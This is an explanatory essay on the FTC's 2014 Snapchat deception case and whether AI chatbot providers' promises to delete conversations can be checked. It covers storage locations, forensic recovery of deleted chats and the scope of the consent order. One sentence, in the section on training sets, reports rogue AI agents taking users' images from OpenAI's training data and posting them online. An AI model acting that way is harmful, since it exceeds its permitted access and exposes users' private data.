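# The FTC's Snapchat case and the checking of AI providers' promises to delete conversations

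## How the FTC polices privacy promises, and where a chatbot conversation is stored

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. It enforces some narrow privacy statutes, but many of its privacy cases rest on a general ban on deceiving consumers. In May 2014 the FTC announced that it had used that ban against Snapchat, a messaging app whose photos and videos were supposed to "disappear forever". Snapchat settled, accepting an order that put its privacy program under outside monitoring for 20 years. AI chatbot companies now make comparable statements. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, let users delete conversations and publish help pages describing what happens next. A deletion promise is any statement by a provider that a user's content is or will be erased, whether in a policy, help page, advertisement or button label.

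Holding AI companies to such promises in the way the FTC held Snapchat to its own requires four premises to be true:

1. The promise is a factual claim that matters to users.
2. It is false if a copy survives that users were led to think was gone.
3. Someone outside the company can find out whether a copy survives.
4. An order can keep the company's later claims true.

The law of deception largely settles what makes a claim material and what makes it false. Finding a copy of a conversation is harder, and depends on where the provider's systems stored it.

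### The three elements of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" but does not define deception. The FTC (1983) set out its working definition in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that drew together its earlier rulings for a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) notes that policy statements do not bind companies as a statute would, but the FTC (2025) still uses the same definition in the current overview of its powers.

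Deception first requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The Commission takes the meaning of an express claim from its words, and the meaning of an implied claim from the impression left by the whole advertisement or transaction. An omission counts when a literally accurate statement gives people a false belief that the missing fact would have corrected. A provider that truthfully says only that a chat has been removed from the user's history may therefore deceive people who take this to mean that the company no longer has the chat. But the Commission sometimes requires proof of what consumers believe. It dismissed a charge that buyers of unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska took them for native handiwork, because the agency's lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this. A dispute about what people understand by "delete" could likewise require a survey.

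The FTC does not have to prove intent to show deception, so even an honest mistake about where data ends up can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead. Intent is still useful as evidence, because the Commission presumes that a claim mattered to consumers if the company knew it was false. Under a rule in an endnote to the 1983 statement, an objective claim in an advertisement implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive for that reason alone. On this reasoning, a provider that advertised complete erasure without checking its backups would be open to a charge of deception before anybody found a surviving copy.

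The Commission judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Sellers are not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Fine print may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline. However, the Commission once accepted that the body of a contest advertisement corrected its headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the body. By that logic, an exception in the box where a user confirms a deletion should count for more than the same exception on a help page.

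Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The Commission presumes that express claims are material. The conduct affected need not be a purchase, so deciding what to type into a chatbot counts, even though many people use chatbots for free. The Commission also does not ask whether a preference is sensible, so a user does not need a reason for wanting a harmless chat erased. An express deletion promise therefore meets the first premise with little argument. The presumption does not apply to some implied claims, which might include a bin icon with no text, and the agency may have to produce evidence that they are material.

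### How a case runs, and when it costs money

FTC investigations usually begin out of public view. When the agency suspects deception, it uses a civil investigative demand, which can require the recipient to provide documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions. The written answers are valuable in cases about deletion because the agency can make a company explain where its data goes. A recipient may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and the Commission may ask a federal court to enforce it.

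Two AI providers are now at this stage. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, relayed reports that the agency would review whether AI companies had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The demands went out within weeks. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) puts each at more than 50 pages and lists marketing materials and internal documents among the things requested. ("Subpoena" is probably loose usage, since the FTC's consumer protection bureau may use only civil investigative demands in cases of this kind.)

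If the Commission has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it may issue a complaint. The company can contest the charges before an administrative law judge, then the full Commission, and then a federal appeals court. A company that would rather settle negotiates over a draft complaint and a proposed order. The result is a consent order, which binds the company to stated duties without a finding or admission that it broke the law. The company also gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission takes public comment on the proposed order, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make it final. In Snapchat's case the commissioners voted 5-0 to accept the settlement for comment. One drawback of settling is that nobody tests the evidence at a hearing, so the complaint remains a set of allegations.

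A first deception offence usually brings no fine. Unless the company has also broken a specific rule or statute, the FTC must first obtain an order against it before it can seek money. For many years the agency avoided this step by suing first-time offenders directly in federal court, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Some routes to payment remain:

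- **Agreement.** A company may agree to pay as part of a settlement. The FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms pay $930,000 in total over claims about an "Active Listening" marketing service.
- **Redress.** After a final order in a contested case, the agency can sue for compensation for consumers, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.
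- **Penalty offences.** The FTC can seek penalties from a company under no earlier order if that company knew its conduct was unlawful and the Commission had already condemned such conduct in a written decision. Consent orders do not count as decisions for this purpose.

A company that violates a final FTC order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. In 2014 the maximum was $16,000. Facebook's $5 billion penalty, which the Congressional Research Service cites, was for violating an earlier FTC order. A first case therefore serves mainly to put a company under an order. After that, the company faces serious financial risk if it breaks the order, but only if someone notices the violation.

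### Where the copies sit

If a user asks ChatGPT about a blood test and attaches a photo of the results, copies of the conversation can be stored in seven kinds of places.

**The user's device.** Some copies may never leave the user's computer. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, which covers the company's coding agent, lists a separate control for deleting archived "local chats". Users can search their own devices, and outsiders can examine devices of the same kind, which is how Snapchat videos that had supposedly disappeared could be found.

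**The live database.** The provider stores the main copy of a conversation, including uploaded files and images, in a chat log. The sidebar history is only a view of that log. When the user deletes a chat, it disappears from the sidebar at once, but the log may last until the end of the retention period, the time a provider keeps data before erasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic each allow themselves up to 30 days, and OpenAI keeps some chats longer for security or legal reasons. One possible legal reason is a preservation order, a court's instruction to keep data that may be evidence. An uploaded photograph can also outlast the chat because ChatGPT can save files separately in an area called Library. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting the chat does not delete a file saved there, though the user can see and remove the file.

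**Backups.** Providers keep spare copies in case a system fails. OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days. During that time, a business customer's software may get the error "File not found in workspace" when it requests the file. The error correctly indicates that the customer can't access the file, but it doesn't prove that every copy has been deleted.

**Safety and human-review stores.** OpenAI's authorised staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. OpenAI also sends selected content to outside firms for safety work and data labelling. It may keep a safety copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days, although the chat never appears in the user's history. OpenAI states that it logs all access to user content. The log could be very useful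 to an investigator, but the company's help pages offer users no way to view it.

**Memory.** ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into later ones, so the blood test may also be kept as a short note about the user's health. Such a note is derived data, which means anything made from a conversation and stored separately, including safety labels and de-identified copies. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the original chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it. The memory summary that users see may omit details, and its "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without deleting the source.

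The **training set** is the stored collection of text and images from which a company trains a model, and users cannot see it. Before adding a chat, a provider may de-identify it by cutting its link to the user's account. OpenAI's deletion promise does not cover chats it has already de-identified, and Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user has allowed training. De-identifying a chat does not necessarily make its content anonymous, and a training set can hold users' original pictures. In September 2026, Deutscher reports, OpenAI disclosed that rogue AI agents had taken ChatGPT users' images from its training data and posted them on outside websites at least 53 times.

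A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. No user could open them and find the blood-test chat, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

A user can therefore check for a deleted chat on the device, in the chat history, in the saved files and in some of the memory. ChatGPT users can also request a data export, which shows the chats still stored in the account. OpenAI compiles that export itself, and a chat's absence from it shows only that the account no longer contains the chat. Users cannot inspect the backups, the review stores, the training set or the weights, so their checks alone cannot support the third premise.

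### Deleting, hiding and opting out

ChatGPT's settings offer three actions that are easy to confuse.

| Action | What the user sees | What happens to the stored chat | What the action does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The chat disappears from the history at once | OpenAI schedules it for erasure, with exceptions | Saved memories, separately saved files, de-identified copies |
| Archive (hide) | The chat leaves the main list | Nothing; it stays until the user deletes it | Every stored copy |
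| Opt out of training | No change to the history | Nothing; the chat stays in the account | Conversations from before the opt-out |

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts by default, and its *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that opting out applies only to new conversations. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer makes the entire conversation available for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Memory is a separate setting, and turning it off does not delete past chats.

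OpenAI's own help pages add to the confusion. The troubleshooting list in *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* still tells users to check a single "Chat history & training" toggle, although the company elsewhere describes history and training as separate controls. A user could understandably conclude that one switch governs both, and under the FTC's 1983 test, a reasonable misreading can be enough to make a claim deceptive.

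## What Snapchat promised and how the promise was shown to be false

Snapchat's wording was much harder to misread. Before sending a photo or video, called a snap, a user set how long the recipient could view it, up to ten seconds. The company told users that the snap was gone for good once that time ran out. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc*, lists Snapchat's statements and describes several ways recipients could keep snaps anyway. These allegations are untested, but outsiders had published some of the main technical findings before the FTC acted, and their accounts largely match the agency's.

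### The claims and their dates

Snapchat launched on iPhones in September 2011 and on Android phones in October 2012. The complaint relies mainly on four statements.

| Statement | Where it appeared | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients can view the message until the timer ends "and then it disappears forever" | App-store descriptions | iPhone: launch to May 2013; Android: launch to June 2013 |
| "No, snaps disappear after the timer runs out" (on whether anyone could view an expired image) | FAQ page on Snapchat's website | October 2012 to October 2013 |
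| "We'll let you know if they take a screenshot!" | App-store descriptions | Same as the first statement |
| "The sender will be notified immediately" (also on screenshots) | FAQ page | October 2012 to February 2013 |

The first two promise deletion about as expressly as possible. Count 1 of the complaint alleges that they were false, and Count 2 alleges the same of the promised screenshot notice.

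Snapchat was more careful in its privacy policy, which Arnold & Porter's *Complaint to FTC* (2013) quotes: "we cannot guarantee that the message contents will be deleted in every case". The App Store description also gained a note that Snapchat could not stop recipients from saving a message with a screenshot or a camera. iClarified's *Snapchat Gets Updated to Bring In App Profiles, New UI and More* (2013) reproduces the description from 5 June 2013 with this note. That version still included the words "disappears forever", although the FTC's complaint dates the end of the iPhone claim to May. The added note may explain that end date, but the FTC gave no reason for it.

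These caveats probably would not have protected Snapchat, given the FTC's view of fine print. The examples in both also involved a recipient capturing the snap while it was on the screen, so a user who read them would have been unlikely to guess that the phone might keep the file after the timer ran out.

### How recipients kept snaps

The earliest warning in the complaint came from a security researcher in June 2012. Caudill (2012), in *Snapchat*, worked out the messages that the iPhone app exchanged with the company's servers. The app logged in, received a list of unopened images and downloaded each one. The server removed an image only after the app reported that the user had viewed it. Deletion therefore depended on recipients using Snapchat's own app, because a third-party program could log in the same way, download the image and never send that report.

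Caudill thought a crude Android program for saving snaps would take a couple of hours to build, and emailed the founders to suggest encrypting the images. One of them replied that an update would come in the "very near future". Snapchat changed its interface, but Caudill reported problems with the new version too. In spring 2013 other developers released snap-saving apps in Apple's and Google's stores. According to the complaint, ten of them had been downloaded as many as 1.7 million times on Google Play alone.

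The complaint quotes the researcher's warning that it would be "pretty easy" to write such a tool. Three lawyers objected to this part of the case soon after the FTC announced it. In *Snap Judgment*, Freeman, Greismann and Fleisher (2014) pointed out that the complaint did not explain whether or how the warning had reached Snapchat. They feared that companies would now have to follow every security researcher's blog and answer for every outside tool that worked with their apps. According to Caudill, a founder replied to the email, which answers the first objection. The second is stronger, because a company cannot control everything that strangers build. But Snapchat could easily have avoided the problem by no longer telling users that snaps disappear forever. The three lawyers themselves accepted that an unqualified claim can break the law even when the company is not at fault.

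**Video files.** In December 2012, BuzzFeed News' *How Anybody Can Secretly Save Your Snapchat Videos Forever* described an even simpler method. A recipient connected an iPhone to a computer, opened Snapchat's "tmp" folder with a free file browser and copied the videos, which stayed there even after the recipient had watched them. Photos did not appear in the folder, as *Snapchat Flaw Preserves "Deleted" Videos* (Brome, 2012) also reported on 28 December.

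According to the complaint, Snapchat stored the videos outside its "sandbox", the private storage area on a phone that other applications cannot open. When BuzzFeed News asked about a fix, Snapchat's founder Evan Spiegel answered that there would "always be ways to reverse engineer technology products". In a note in the article, an editor objected that using a free file browser hardly counts as reverse engineering. Facebook's rival app, Poke, had a similar weakness before a video was viewed, and Facebook promised a fix "shortly". Snapchat did not fix its own flaw until October 2013, when it began encrypting videos. Until that month, it also continued to deny on its FAQ page that anyone could view an expired image.

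Snapchat promised to tell senders when a recipient took a screenshot of their message. On iPhones running software older than iOS 7, a recipient could take one undetected by pressing the Home button twice in quick succession. In its complaint, the FTC called this method "widely publicized" but did not name who found it.

The FTC used the button trick only to support Count 2. It also mentioned ordinary screenshots, but it relied on the file browser and the third-party apps to show that snaps might not disappear. It stressed that these tools were free or cheap and required little technical knowledge and no changes to the phone's operating system. This strengthened the case because Snapchat could not dismiss the surviving copies as the work of a few experts.

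Counts 3 to 5 allege that Snapchat collected location data and address-book contacts although its privacy policy or sign-up screen led users to believe it did not. Count 6 alleges that the company misrepresented its security, which was weak enough for attackers to compile a database of 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers, according to the FTC's *Snapchat, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2014).

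### The forensic finding and EPIC's complaint

In May 2013 Richard Hickman, an examiner at Decipher Forensics, a small Utah firm, showed that Android phones kept expired photos as well. He sent some snaps, let them expire and searched the receiving phone with a commercial forensic program. KSL's *'Deleted' Snapchat photos saved in phone data, can be examined as evidence* reports that he found them in a folder called RECEIVED_IMAGES_SNAPS. Snapchat had added ".nomedia" to the end of each file name, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Snapchat’s expired snaps are not deleted, just hidden* explains is a standard Android marker that tells other apps to ignore a file. When Hickman removed the ending, he could view the pictures again.

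Hickman found the expired snaps easier to recover than deleted photos taken with the phone's ordinary camera. When a user deletes a camera photo, the phone marks its space as free and may soon write over it. But the phone still treated the space holding the expired snaps as occupied.

His method took about six hours per phone, mostly to copy the data, and his firm charged $300 to $500. Los Angeles Times' *Vanished Snapchat photos can be restored, data retrieval firm says* (2013) reports that it had worked on every Android phone he had tried, but he had not tried every model or attempted to recover videos. Soon afterwards, a YouTube user, Nick Keck, posted a video in which he used an ordinary file browser to find a Snapchat video he had already viewed on his iPhone. Keck said it had taken a few minutes of his lunch break, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Snapchat's woes escalate with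 complaint to FTC*.

Snapchat responded to the publicity on 9 May with *How Snaps Are Stored And Deleted* (2013). The company said that its app sent the phone a normal "delete" instruction, usually at once and sometimes after a minute or two. This instruction did not wipe the data, and Snapchat conceded that forensic tools could sometimes recover deleted files. Hickman told Digital Trends that Snapchat's account was inaccurate, because the snap had remained on the phone in every test he had run. The weakness Snapchat conceded was common to all phones, but Hickman had found files that the app had apparently only hidden.

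A week after Snapchat's post, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, filed a complaint with the FTC arguing that the promise of disappearing photos was likely to mislead reasonable consumers. EPIC asked the agency to investigate and to make Snapchat correct its deceptive statements and improve its security so that photos were really deleted. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Snapchat Settlement* (2015) says that EPIC filed the complaint after a researcher found that others could retrieve expired photos, and that the FTC's investigation followed the complaint.

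Yet the FTC's complaint never mentions the ".nomedia" files. The agency did not explain the omission, but its emphasis on free, simple tools suggests that it left the files out because Snapchat had a ready response to evidence from forensic recovery but not to evidence from a file browser. Hickman's work probably helped more in starting the case than in proving it.

### Phones and servers

All of this evidence on deletion was device-side, meaning that an outsider could get it from a user's device or from that device's exchanges with the provider. Hickman and Keck examined phones that had received snaps, and Caudill studied what a program could do if it logged in as a recipient. Server-side evidence concerns what the provider's own computers still hold. The FTC's complaint does not allege that Snapchat kept viewed snaps on its servers.

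In its May 2013 post, Snapchat promised that it deleted a snap from its servers once all recipients had opened it, and deleted unopened snaps after 30 days. That October, in *Who Can View My Snaps and Stories*, it said that unopened snaps were stored in a database on Google's cloud service and that it could retrieve them, as it had to in order to deliver them. It also said that it had given police unopened snaps in response to about a dozen search warrants since May 2013, and that only two people at the company had access to the tool for retrieving snaps by hand. Police requests sometimes obliged Snapchat to preserve snaps for a time, but the company did not say whether a preserved snap stayed on its servers after the recipient had opened it.

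Outsiders could check only part of this. The warrants confirm that unopened snaps were on the servers, which nobody disputed. For opened snaps, the best outside evidence was Caudill's observation that there no longer seemed to be a way to download an image after the app reported that a user had viewed it. Caudill would have seen the same thing whether Snapchat had erased the image or had kept it and stopped sending it out. Journalists had no better information, and the BuzzFeed News article that exposed the surviving videos also said that Snapchat quickly deleted content from its servers.

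None of this suggests that Snapchat was lying about its servers. The FTC may have questioned the company about them and been satisfied with the answers. But a complaint lists only the violations the agency alleges, so leaving a point out does not clear the company on it.

Suppose that, contrary to what the FTC alleged, the app had erased every snap from the recipient's phone, no other program could connect to the service, and the screenshot notice always worked. Suppose also that Snapchat had secretly kept a copy of every viewed snap on its servers. How much of the complaint could the FTC still have written?

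Paragraphs 1 to 8, which describe the company and its promises, could stay as they are. So could paragraph 16, which says that Snapchat told users their messages would disappear forever, and the paragraphs on location, contacts and security. But paragraphs 9 to 12, which describe how recipients could save snaps with outside tools, would have to go. Paragraph 17, which alleges that the promise was false, would then have no support, because it relies on those four paragraphs. Paragraph 13 would still be true, since a recipient could take a screenshot, but the FTC did not rely on it for Count 1. Count 2 would fail because the screenshot notice would be accurate.

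In this imagined case, the promise would be at least as false as in the real one. Users might well be worse off, because one company would hold everybody's snaps instead of some recipients holding a few. But Caudill, Hickman and Keck could have repeated all their tests and found nothing wrong. To support paragraph 17, the FTC would have needed evidence from inside the company, such as internal documents or an employee's account. The FTC can demand such evidence, but it needs some reason to start asking, which people with phones had given it in the real case. False claims about server copies have been discovered in other ways in other cases.

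The Snapchat complaint therefore gives the second premise broad support. In the FTC's view, a surviving copy made the promise false even if an outside app had saved it on somebody else's phone. The complaint supports the third premise only for copies that outsiders could reach. That limit matters for chatbots because a message to ChatGPT or Claude goes to the provider, whose deletion promise is in question. A snap went to another user, who could examine the phone it arrived on and had no reason to protect Snapchat.

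### Recovering deleted chats from a phone's memory

Some AI assistants run entirely on a phone, and investigators can now examine these with something close to Hickman's method. In 2026 Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented ORISA, a tool that recovers conversations the user has deleted. Their paper, *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, begins with an Android app called Iris, which is advertised as "Privacy-Focused". They found no record of chats in the phone's permanent storage. But when they started a new chat, which deleted the old one, the old chat's data remained in the phone's working memory because the app had discarded its reference to the data without overwriting it.

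Two kinds of leftover data matter. The first is the list of tokens, the numbers that stand for words or pieces of words in the conversation. The second is the key-value cache, which holds the results of the model's calculations on each token so that it does not have to repeat them. ORISA needs a copy of the running app's memory and a copy of its stored files. It then works in five steps:

1. It finds the exact model file that the app was using, by matching technical details in memory against the files in storage.
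2. It locates the tokens and turns them back into text.
3. It locates the key-value cache, including parts that the app no longer counts as active.
4. It rearranges the recovered cache to fit a larger context window, the span of text that the model can take into account at once.
5. It loads everything into a fresh session, which an investigator can question about the deleted conversation.

Xu and colleagues tested 10 Android apps with 3 models and 2 context window sizes, for a total of 60 configurations. In each, they typed invented project notes, such as a code name or a PIN, until the conversation was at least twice as long as the window. Then they deleted the chat and copied the memory. ORISA recovered every token that had still been inside the window and, on average, about 38% of the older tokens, which the model could no longer use.

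In one case study, the researchers entered 100 facts into an app called ChatterUI and then deleted the chat. Only 14 facts were still in the original session's context window at that point, but the restored session correctly listed 26. The tool thus recovered more than the live session could have used, though about three-quarters of the facts were missing from the restored session's answer.

The restored session's answers are also less reliable evidence than the recovered text. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues put 450 questions to the original sessions and to the restored copies, and both made the same numbers of mistakes. They conclude that investigators can treat the copy's answers as credible evidence of what the original would have said. But the original's answers could also be wrong about what the user typed. Of the 150 questions about things nobody had mentioned, the models answered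 26 with invented facts, including a client passphrase. Someone trying to prove that a deleted chat survived would do better to rely on the tokens, which convert directly back into the words of the conversation.

ORISA works only if the app is still running when investigators obtain the phone, and new conversations can overwrite the old data. Copying an app's memory also requires deep access to the device. The researchers gave themselves administrator rights on a Google Pixel 6, and they note that police often rely on specialist tools and undisclosed security flaws.

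The method would not work on a cloud chatbot, even with perfect access to the phone. The model runs on the provider's computers, which hold the tokens and the key-value cache, and the phone has no copy of either for ORISA to find. Xu and colleagues consider cloud services easier for the police, because providers routinely log conversations and can hand them over in response to a subpoena or warrant. That helps an investigator if the provider admits to having the conversation. If the provider says it has deleted the conversation, examining the user's phone cannot show whether that is true.

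## What the 2014 order requires and what force it has for other companies

An outsider with a phone cannot check what a company keeps on its servers, but a company under an FTC order must let the agency see some of its internal records. The FTC approved the final order against Snapchat in a 5-0 vote, and the order took effect in December 2014. The company, now called Snap, must follow it until at least December 2034.

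### The eight parts of the order

Part I of the FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Snap from misrepresenting, expressly or by implication, how far it protects the privacy, security or confidentiality of users' information. One example is "the extent to which a message is deleted after being viewed by the recipient". The others concern screenshots and other ways of saving a message, the kinds of information Snap collects, and its precautions against misuse.

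These examples closely follow the charges in the complaint, but the wording on deletion is broader. The complaint was about copies on recipients' phones. Part I does not specify where a surviving copy has to be, so a false statement about deletion from Snap's own servers would breach it too.

Part II requires Snap to run a comprehensive privacy program, describe it in writing, and make at least one employee accountable for it. Snap must identify foreseeable privacy risks, set up controls against them and regularly test or monitor those controls, choose service providers that can protect the data, and revise the program when its business changes. The order defines the risks as unauthorised "collection, use, or disclosure" of information and does not mention keeping information for longer than users were told. Snap could sensibly count that as a privacy risk, and would then have to test its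 deletion systems, but that decision is largely up to Snap.

Part III requires an independent professional to produce periodic reports, called assessments, on the privacy program. The assessor needs at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection, and an FTC official must approve them. The first assessment covered the first 180 days. Later assessments each cover two years until 20 years have passed, and five of those two-year periods should have ended by the end of 2025.

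Each assessment must describe Snap's privacy controls, explain why they suit Snap's size and the sensitivity of its data, and explain how they meet the requirements of Part II. The assessor must also certify that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. But Part III does not require the assessor to compare Snap's public statements with what its systems do.

Snap had to send the initial assessment to the FTC within ten days of its completion. It keeps the later ones and hands them over only if the agency asks. EPIC had urged the FTC to make the assessments public, but the final order does not require this.

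Part IV is probably the most useful to anyone investigating a deletion promise. Snap must keep four kinds of records for five years and show them to the FTC on request, unless a legal privilege protects them:

- its statements to consumers about privacy, with all the materials it relied on in making them
- consumer complaints about conduct that the order prohibits, and its replies
- any documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance
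- the materials behind each assessment.

If an engineer at Snap reported in a 2027 memo that the program that deletes viewed snaps had been failing for a month, Snap would have to keep the memo until 2032 and produce it if the FTC asked. The FTC would not need to suspect anything before asking, but it would have to think to ask. The duty is also of little use if nobody at Snap writes the problem down.

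Getting documents from a company under no order can take years. In a case about the dating app OkCupid, the FTC asked a court to enforce a civil investigative demand in May 2022, and the court granted the request in part in June 2025, according to the agency's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The FTC sued in March 2026, alleging that OkCupid had shared users' photos and locations with an unrelated company, contrary to its privacy promises. A company under an order like Snap's could also resist a request for documents, but it would risk breaching the order.

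Parts V to VII are administrative. Snap must give copies of the order to its managers and relevant staff and obtain signed acknowledgments. It must normally notify the FTC at least 30 days before a merger, a bankruptcy filing or a similar change. It had to report in writing on its compliance within 90 days, and must send a further report within ten days of any FTC request.

Under Part VIII, the order ends on 23 December 2034 or 20 years after the latest federal court complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. A complaint filed in January 2030 would extend it to January 2050, unless the court dismissed the case or found no violation.

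### What the order leaves out

Snapchat paid nothing, as is usual for a first deception offence. The order did not require the company to delete anything, including old messages and the address-book contacts it had allegedly collected without telling users. It also sets no limit on how long Snap may keep messages. Part I would allow the company to keep every snap permanently as long as it was honest about this.

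The order also does not require a test of deletion, such as sending a snap, letting it expire and then looking for copies on the phone and the servers. Richard Hickman had done the phone part of that test in about six hours.

A company can therefore satisfy the ban in Part I by promising less. Snapchat's help page now says that its servers "are designed to automatically delete" snaps once all recipients have viewed them. Snap's privacy page warns that other users can always take a screenshot or save things with a third-party app. Whether or not the order prompted these changes, the warning covers much of what the FTC complained about in 2014. The more accurate description is useful to users, but recipients can still keep the snaps they receive.

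### Whether the order covers chats with My AI

In 2023, Snap launched a chatbot called My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users*. The FTC's order is nine years older than My AI, but it protects "covered information", which includes "any communications or content" sent or stored through Snap's products. A user's messages to My AI easily fit that description. The bot's replies probably do too, though Snap could argue that a generic recipe, for example, is not information "from or about an individual consumer", which the definition also requires.

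The example about deletion in Part I fits a chatbot less well, because it refers to a message that a "recipient" has viewed. But the examples do not limit the ban, so a false claim about deleting My AI chats would still breach it.

An express claim of that kind would be hard to find, because Snap discloses that it keeps conversations with My AI until the user asks it to delete them or deletes the account. Its practice with messages between friends is the opposite, and the My AI policy appears on the same page under the heading "Deletion Is Our Default". Someone used to disappearing messages might well assume that chats with the bot disappear too. If Snap's app encouraged this belief, the FTC could allege an implied misrepresentation. Snap would point to its disclosure, and the agency might need a survey to show what users believed.

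### What became of the My AI complaint

Although the order concerned disappearing photos, it gave the FTC a reason to examine My AI, a chatbot that did not exist when Snapchat settled. On 16 January 2025 the agency announced that it had referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Justice Department. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) explains that the investigation began with a review of Snap's compliance with the 2014 order, and that the agency also looked into other possible violations of the FTC Act.

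But the statement describes the complaint as about "risks and harms to young users". It does not mention deletion or say whether the FTC thought Snap had broken the order. The complaint itself is not public.

The FTC authorised the statement by three votes to none, with Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak absent. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, objected that the complaint misread section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech. He could not give detailed reasons while the complaint was secret, but promised to do so if the Justice Department filed it. Snap told the Los Angeles Times that the complaint lacked concrete evidence and identified no tangible harm. By then President-elect Trump had picked Ferguson to lead the agency.

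The Justice Department never filed the complaint. The FTC Act gives the department 45 days to act on such a referral, after which the FTC may sue on its own. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* says that this period ran out, the complaint returned to the FTC, and the FTC has taken no further action on it. *Snap tells investors 'no indication' of FTC action over 'My AI' chatbot* (Swift, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Snap had softened its warnings to investors about the case.

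The FTC's records are consistent with Snap's account. The agency's list of federal court cases at 30 June 2026 shows no injunction or civil penalty case against Snap. Its case page, *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant*, lists only the two statements from January 2025. The FTC has not said that it has dropped the matter, but there is no public sign that it is pursuing it. Because nobody has filed a complaint in court, the order is still due to end in December 2034.

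The FTC does sue over broken orders in other cases. In September 2025 the government sued the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, alleging that it had misled customers in violation of a 2022 order. The court approved a settlement with a civil penalty in January 2026, according to the same FTC list. Snap's order gives the agency similar power, but the commissioners decide whether to use it, and a new majority can decline to pursue a case that the old one approved.

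State governments can act separately under their own consumer protection laws. West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026, alleging that the company had misled families about safety and released My AI to minors without adequate testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state also challenges a statement in Snap's privacy policy that the company does not share private communications with service providers. These allegations are unproven, but the one about service providers is more relevant to whether copies survive deletion than anything in the FTC's statement, because users may not know that a service provider holds a copy.

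### What the order is worth as a precedent

The order binds Snap, its successors and the people who act for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are not parties to it. Snap must require its service providers by contract to protect users' information, but the FTC could not use the order to penalise OpenAI for a false promise about ChatGPT.

A precedent is an earlier decision on a question of law that a later court must follow or, if the earlier court had no authority over it, may find persuasive. The Snapchat order is not a precedent, because no court or judge decided whether the company had broken the law. The order's formal findings cover only the company's identity, the FTC's jurisdiction and the public interest in the proceeding. If the FTC sued OpenAI over deleted chats, OpenAI could therefore contest every point, including whether a copy on somebody else's phone makes a deletion promise false.

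Companies pay more attention to these orders than their legal status would suggest. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the agency's settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Nearly all FTC privacy cases end in settlements, so there are few court rulings to consult. But the agency publishes its complaints and orders, and tends to treat similar conduct in similar ways. Lawyers who advise companies therefore study these documents to predict what the FTC will object to next, as the three lawyers who criticised the Snapchat complaint did in 2014.

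The main objection is that common law comes from judges who hear both sides and give reasons. A company may settle with the FTC because fighting is slow and expensive, even if it has a good defence. No court then tests the agency's legal theory, and later commissioners are free to abandon it. Ferguson's statement shows how deeply commissioners can disagree about the law. Other commissioners thought the chatbot violated section 5, while Ferguson thought they had misread the law.

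A federal appeals court took a position between these views in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel company's data security. It thought consent orders did little to help companies work out what section 5 required, because the orders contain no admission of liability and mostly set out future duties. But it thought the FTC's complaints could help warn companies that their own practices might be unlawful.

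For an AI provider, the Snapchat complaint is a better guide than the order. The complaint's first count mostly avoids the objection about untested theories, because a false express claim is the most ordinary kind of deception. The suggestion that Snapchat should have acted on a researcher's warning is more novel, so a provider would have better grounds for disputing it.

### Whether a deletion promise is a factual claim that matters

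The comparison with Snapchat depends on all four premises set out at the start. The first is that a deletion promise is a factual claim that matters to users.

Part I of the order assumes that premise, because a company can misrepresent the extent of deletion only if there is a fact about how much it deletes. The promise "we delete chats within 30 days" concerns the future, but it also describes how the provider's systems work on the day the user reads it. If the provider has no process for deleting chats, the promise is a false statement from the start, and not only a breach of contract once the 30 days have passed.

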